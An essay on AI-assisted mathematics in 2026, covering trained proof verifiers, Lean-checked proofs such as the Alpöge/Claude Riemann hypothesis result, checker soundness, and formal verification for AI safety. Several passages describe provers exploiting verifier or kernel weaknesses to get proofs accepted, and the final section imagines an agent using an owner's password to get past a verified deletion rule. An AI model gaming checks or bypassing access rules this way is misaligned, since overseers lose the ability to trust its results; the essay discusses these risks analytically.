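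They then trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. The prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to 64 checks on each candidate proof. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are good evidence that a trained verifier can guide a prover towards correct proofs. Shao and colleagues still call a proof "guaranteed" only if a proof assistant has accepted it.

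Training a verifier on expert judgements helps, but it still makes mistakes. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Zijian Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then asked language models to judge them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 per cent of the valid proofs but also 62.1 per cent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9 per cent of the valid proofs and 26.7 per cent of the invalid ones. The researchers also trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, and had it accept a proof only if eight separate readings all found it correct. On 94 proofs that it had not seen in training, it accepted 79.4 per cent of the valid ones and 15.0 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

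Repeated readings have the same weakness as majority voting. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), models with a simple prompt repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs. A system that checked every step strictly found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of the 11 valid ones, a promising result from a small sample. It also helps to have a different model check the proof. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, found that a model judges its own proofs poorly but judges another model's proofs competently.

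Error rates like these are averages over models' attempts at correct proofs. Soundness is a much stricter standard, because it has to hold even against a prover that searches for errors the verifier will accept. Training a prover to score well with a verifier amounts to such a search, even if nobody intends to deceive. If a verifier misses 15 per cent of ordinary mistakes, there are probably many errors it would accept that this training could find.

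Some researchers now use formal checks to help review informal proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) combines a model's review with formal evidence about parts of the proof. On university-level proofs, it found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 84.5 per cent of cases, compared with 75.0 per cent when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use Lean only to label the training data for a small verifier, which is trained and run on proofs in ordinary language alone. They had Claude models write proofs with each step in both ordinary language and Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in. Lean then identified the first step that failed, and another model judged whether the fault lay in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human marking.

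The small verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7 per cent of test proofs, up from 48.2 per cent before training. The same model scored 60.3 per cent when trained on an older set of human labels. The verifier was of modest practical benefit in choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, picking a correct proof 35.9 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for a random choice. Much larger models judged olympiad-level proofs better than the small verifier did, without special training. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 85.4 per cent, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs.

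The labels are also less exact than Lean's verdicts. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 failed steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. Most of these were correct steps with faulty Lean translations, so the verifier had learned from some correct steps labeled as errors.

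## What have machine-checked proofs shown by 2026, and what do they leave unchecked?

Wu and Szegedy told the journalist Christoph Drösser that within two to three years mathematics would be "solved" in the sense that chess is, meaning that machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Drösser put this forecast to the mathematician Terence Tao in a 2024 interview, Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*. Tao said that in three years he expected AI to be a "great co-pilot" that could fill in a step a mathematician believed but couldn't prove. He did not think mathematics would be solved, though he allowed that another major breakthrough might change that, and he called the time frame "maybe a little bit aggressive". If AI did learn to do today's mathematics, he said, people would move on to a higher kind.

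Kontorovich considered a similar prospect at a 2023 workshop, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). He imagined an AI solving the Riemann hypothesis with a proof that might be beautiful or completely incomprehensible. He asked how anyone would certify that the results of a model trained only on language were correct, even if it could solve professional-level problems and write up its results in ordinary language. He doubted that such a model would reason reliably at that level, and expected progress to come from pairing a language model with a proof assistant that certified its steps.

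### The Riemann hypothesis

Three years later, an AI did help to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function takes a complex number and outputs zero for some inputs, called zeros. Some are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

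On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He released no paper with it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean, and a four-page note that sketched the mathematics only in fragments.

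A day later Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish:

| What had to be true | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory, by reading it |
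| The code compiles | Computers belonging to dozens of people, which all produced the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a lookalike | Two comparison programs, using a separate file that contained only the statement |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers |

Only the first check depended on human judgement, and the text to be judged is very short. This is the definition in Mathlib:

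```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Zeta is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there and the statement has to exclude 1 explicitly.

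A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on its formalization, including the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, more than a year before the proof appeared. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit the proof, so the verifier committed first, as in the prover-verifier games. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions lacked this protection. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, they were written for the release, and in two of them a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that would otherwise make the claim false, so people had to read those clauses afresh.

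The statements of other theorems are much harder for people to check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. What that theorem says depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. A botched definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so unprovable. He also looked at the Lean code that OpenAI published with 290 of its AI-generated results in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily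 have assumed it did.

The machine checks in the work on the Riemann hypothesis are easy to repeat. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted everything. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems rest and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but fixed programs determined whether the proof passed. He published the scripts, and people at other institutions got the same result on their own machines.

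On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, with six kernels accepting it. The original was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be, but the extra length did not make the proof less certain.

The prose that came with the code was less reliable. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of the proof of more than 250,000 pages, and commentators repeated the figure as fact. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that three days later he admitted it was a joke.

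Wu and Szegedy's forecast looks accurate on timing. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. It is harder to tell from this one case whether machines are now better than any human at finding proofs, because a specialist guided the work. Alpöge says he steered Claude to the right setting, after which it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *Re*, Borretti, 2026). In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in handling AI and how much from access to better models. OpenAI's October results are stronger evidence on this question, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to *A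 claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Tao's prediction of a co-pilot was too modest, although he had left room for a breakthrough.

### Was Lean the route or the certificate?

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad suggest that formal proof was not essential for AI to become good at mathematics, though it may have helped beyond certifying results. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that wrote formal proofs. A year later its Gemini Deep Think reached gold, solving five of the six problems perfectly in ordinary language. Other researchers got gold-level results from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 by having the model repeatedly solve a problem and check its solution.

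Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, applied the informal approach to research mathematics. One component of their system, Aletheia, writes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third revises it, all in ordinary language. Aletheia produced all the mathematical content of one research paper, on constants in arithmetic geometry, without human help.

Its record also shows why Kontorovich's question mattered. In December 2025 the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 Paul Erdős problems listed as open in a public database. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians then spent weeks checking them and reached a verdict on 200. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, so faithfulness is a problem for informal answers too. Only 13 correctly answered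 the intended question.

A stronger version did much better two months later on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions were not yet public. It answered six and declined the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged all six correct, counting the better of two runs, but two of the seven disagreed on one problem. People certify informal proofs through this kind of expert review, which is slow and sometimes ends in disagreement.

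Alpöge's account of the work on the Riemann hypothesis also suggests that the arguments were found first and formally checked afterwards. He describes combining two ideas that had first worked in a toy setting, and then says that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments". Lean may still have helped during the discovery by catching errors before Claude built on them. Earlier training on checked proofs may also have made Claude a better mathematician, as Szegedy would expect. Alpöge's remarks do not settle either point.

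Wu's hybrid has held up well as a working method. The big projects of 2026 broadly follow the plan of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, starting with an informal proof and ending with a checked formal one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls autoformalization "a practical reality". He led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 years of human labour and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took AI 11 days and came to 13 million lines. The technique is also spreading to ordinary research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

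However, the hybrid certifies only the theorem, not the informal argument that led to it. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another 2026 result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a successful check of the Lean proof may be no evidence that the written proof is correct. This is the same problem as the repaired draft of 2022, now affecting headline results, and it misleads anyone who reads the written proof believing that Lean has checked it.

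In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the formalization specialists Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) grant that AI now proves theorems remarkably well "both formally and informally". They support formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but they expect a rushed attempt to waste resources at best and, more likely, to do lasting damage.

### Flaws in the checking software

Proof checkers can contain mistakes because people write them. Buzzard notes on Xena that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw in the kernel that could let it accept an invalid proof, and may well have others. Such bugs mattered less when the only users were mathematicians who wanted their theorems to be true. Training that rewards a model for getting proofs accepted also rewards it for exploiting any weakness in the kernel or the software around it.

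The usual safeguard is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so that a false proof would pass only if they all shared a flaw. For the Riemann hypothesis, two of the checkers came with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Volunteers ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Maier reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented many of these runs, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

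This reply depends on people running the checks, which takes time and hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That was sensible, but it meant the outside expert was checking the company's proof on a computer the company had supplied. For the Riemann hypothesis, enough people had large machines of their own. A less famous theorem may not attract any volunteers, and Buzzard says that for many of OpenAI's October results, nobody has yet run all the tests he recommends.

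### A correct proof that nobody can explain

According to Maier, as of 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Its 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one central inequality and two estimates, and proves the estimates from published theorems. The inequality rests on thirteen further claims, none of which the guide proves outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

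Many mathematicians would say that such a proof establishes the result but doesn't provide the understanding they also want from a proof. Persiflage tells students that "understanding is the goal", not being first to prove something by pressing a button. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

Readable proofs also have problems. That same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months, but Torres recounts that within about eight hours, people using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in it.

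Tao had already addressed the complaint about understanding in 2024, when he predicted an "industry of people trying to extract insight from AI proofs". He suggested deleting one of a proof's hypotheses to see whether the proof still works. Formal proofs suit this experiment because the computer immediately shows which steps fail. Sernau's shorter version, which also comes in a "readable" edition of 300,000 lines, appeared five days after the original. So there is some reason to expect that people will understand the proof, though it may take years.

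Understanding a proof matters less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. But it is also how people notice that they have proved the wrong thing, or that a result won't carry over to the case they care about. The kernel's check also gives no information about how a model arrived at its proof. A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that Claude can reach a correct result, but would tell a user very little about how well it reasons when nothing is checking its work.

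### From proofs to conduct

At xAI's launch in 2023, a team member not named in the transcript said that the company cared about mathematics because a computer can verify a proof automatically. The speaker said that once the company could do that, it would try to expand to "more fuzzier areas" where "there's no mathematical truth anymore", but did not say how.

Researchers have been proving properties of software for decades. In 2009 they finished CompCert, a fully verified compiler (a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions) for the language C. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, the engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then run the model and the real code on the same inputs to check that their outputs match. The proof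 covers the model, and only testing connects the model to the software that customers use.

A toy example in the same spirit shows how much depends on that connection. Suppose a company wants to stop AI agents from deleting other people's files:

```
structure Request where
  sender : String
  owner  : String

def mayDelete (r : Request) : Bool := r.sender == r.owner

theorem owner_only (r : Request) (h : mayDelete r = true) :
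    r.sender = r.owner := by
  simpa [mayDelete] using h
```

Each request to delete a file carries two names, the sender's and the owner's, and the rule allows the request only if they match. Lean accepts a proof of the theorem that every permitted request comes from the file's owner. If an agent gets the owner's password, its request will carry the owner's name and the system will delete the file. The theorem is still true because it only covers whether the two names match, not whether the sender's name identifies the real sender.

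This rule at least has a formal statement. "Don't delete anything the user still needs" and "don't mislead the user about what you did" have no formal statement that everybody would accept, so people check them with their own judgement or with trained verifiers, both of which make errors.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro are more hopeful. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose building AI systems and the hardware they run on, each with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. A powerful AI could find the proof, and a simple program could check it. Like Szegedy, they rely on the fact that no intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement in a sound system.

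Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof gives a guarantee about a system of symbols, and that the guarantee extends to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world accurately. Software can be described very well, but the dangers that worry people most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough. For example, proving that a DNA-printing machine will never produce a dangerous virus would require defining "dangerous" in terms of DNA sequences, and biologists can't reliably predict from an unfamiliar sequence what it will do in a human body. More powerful provers would not remove this difficulty, because the missing knowledge of biology has to come from experiments.

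Dickson's objection does not rule out narrower guarantees. If the identity checks and the underlying hardware also work, a verified access rule could limit the damage a dishonest agent does, though it would not make the agent honest. Such rules can be worth having even when nobody can write down what good conduct is.
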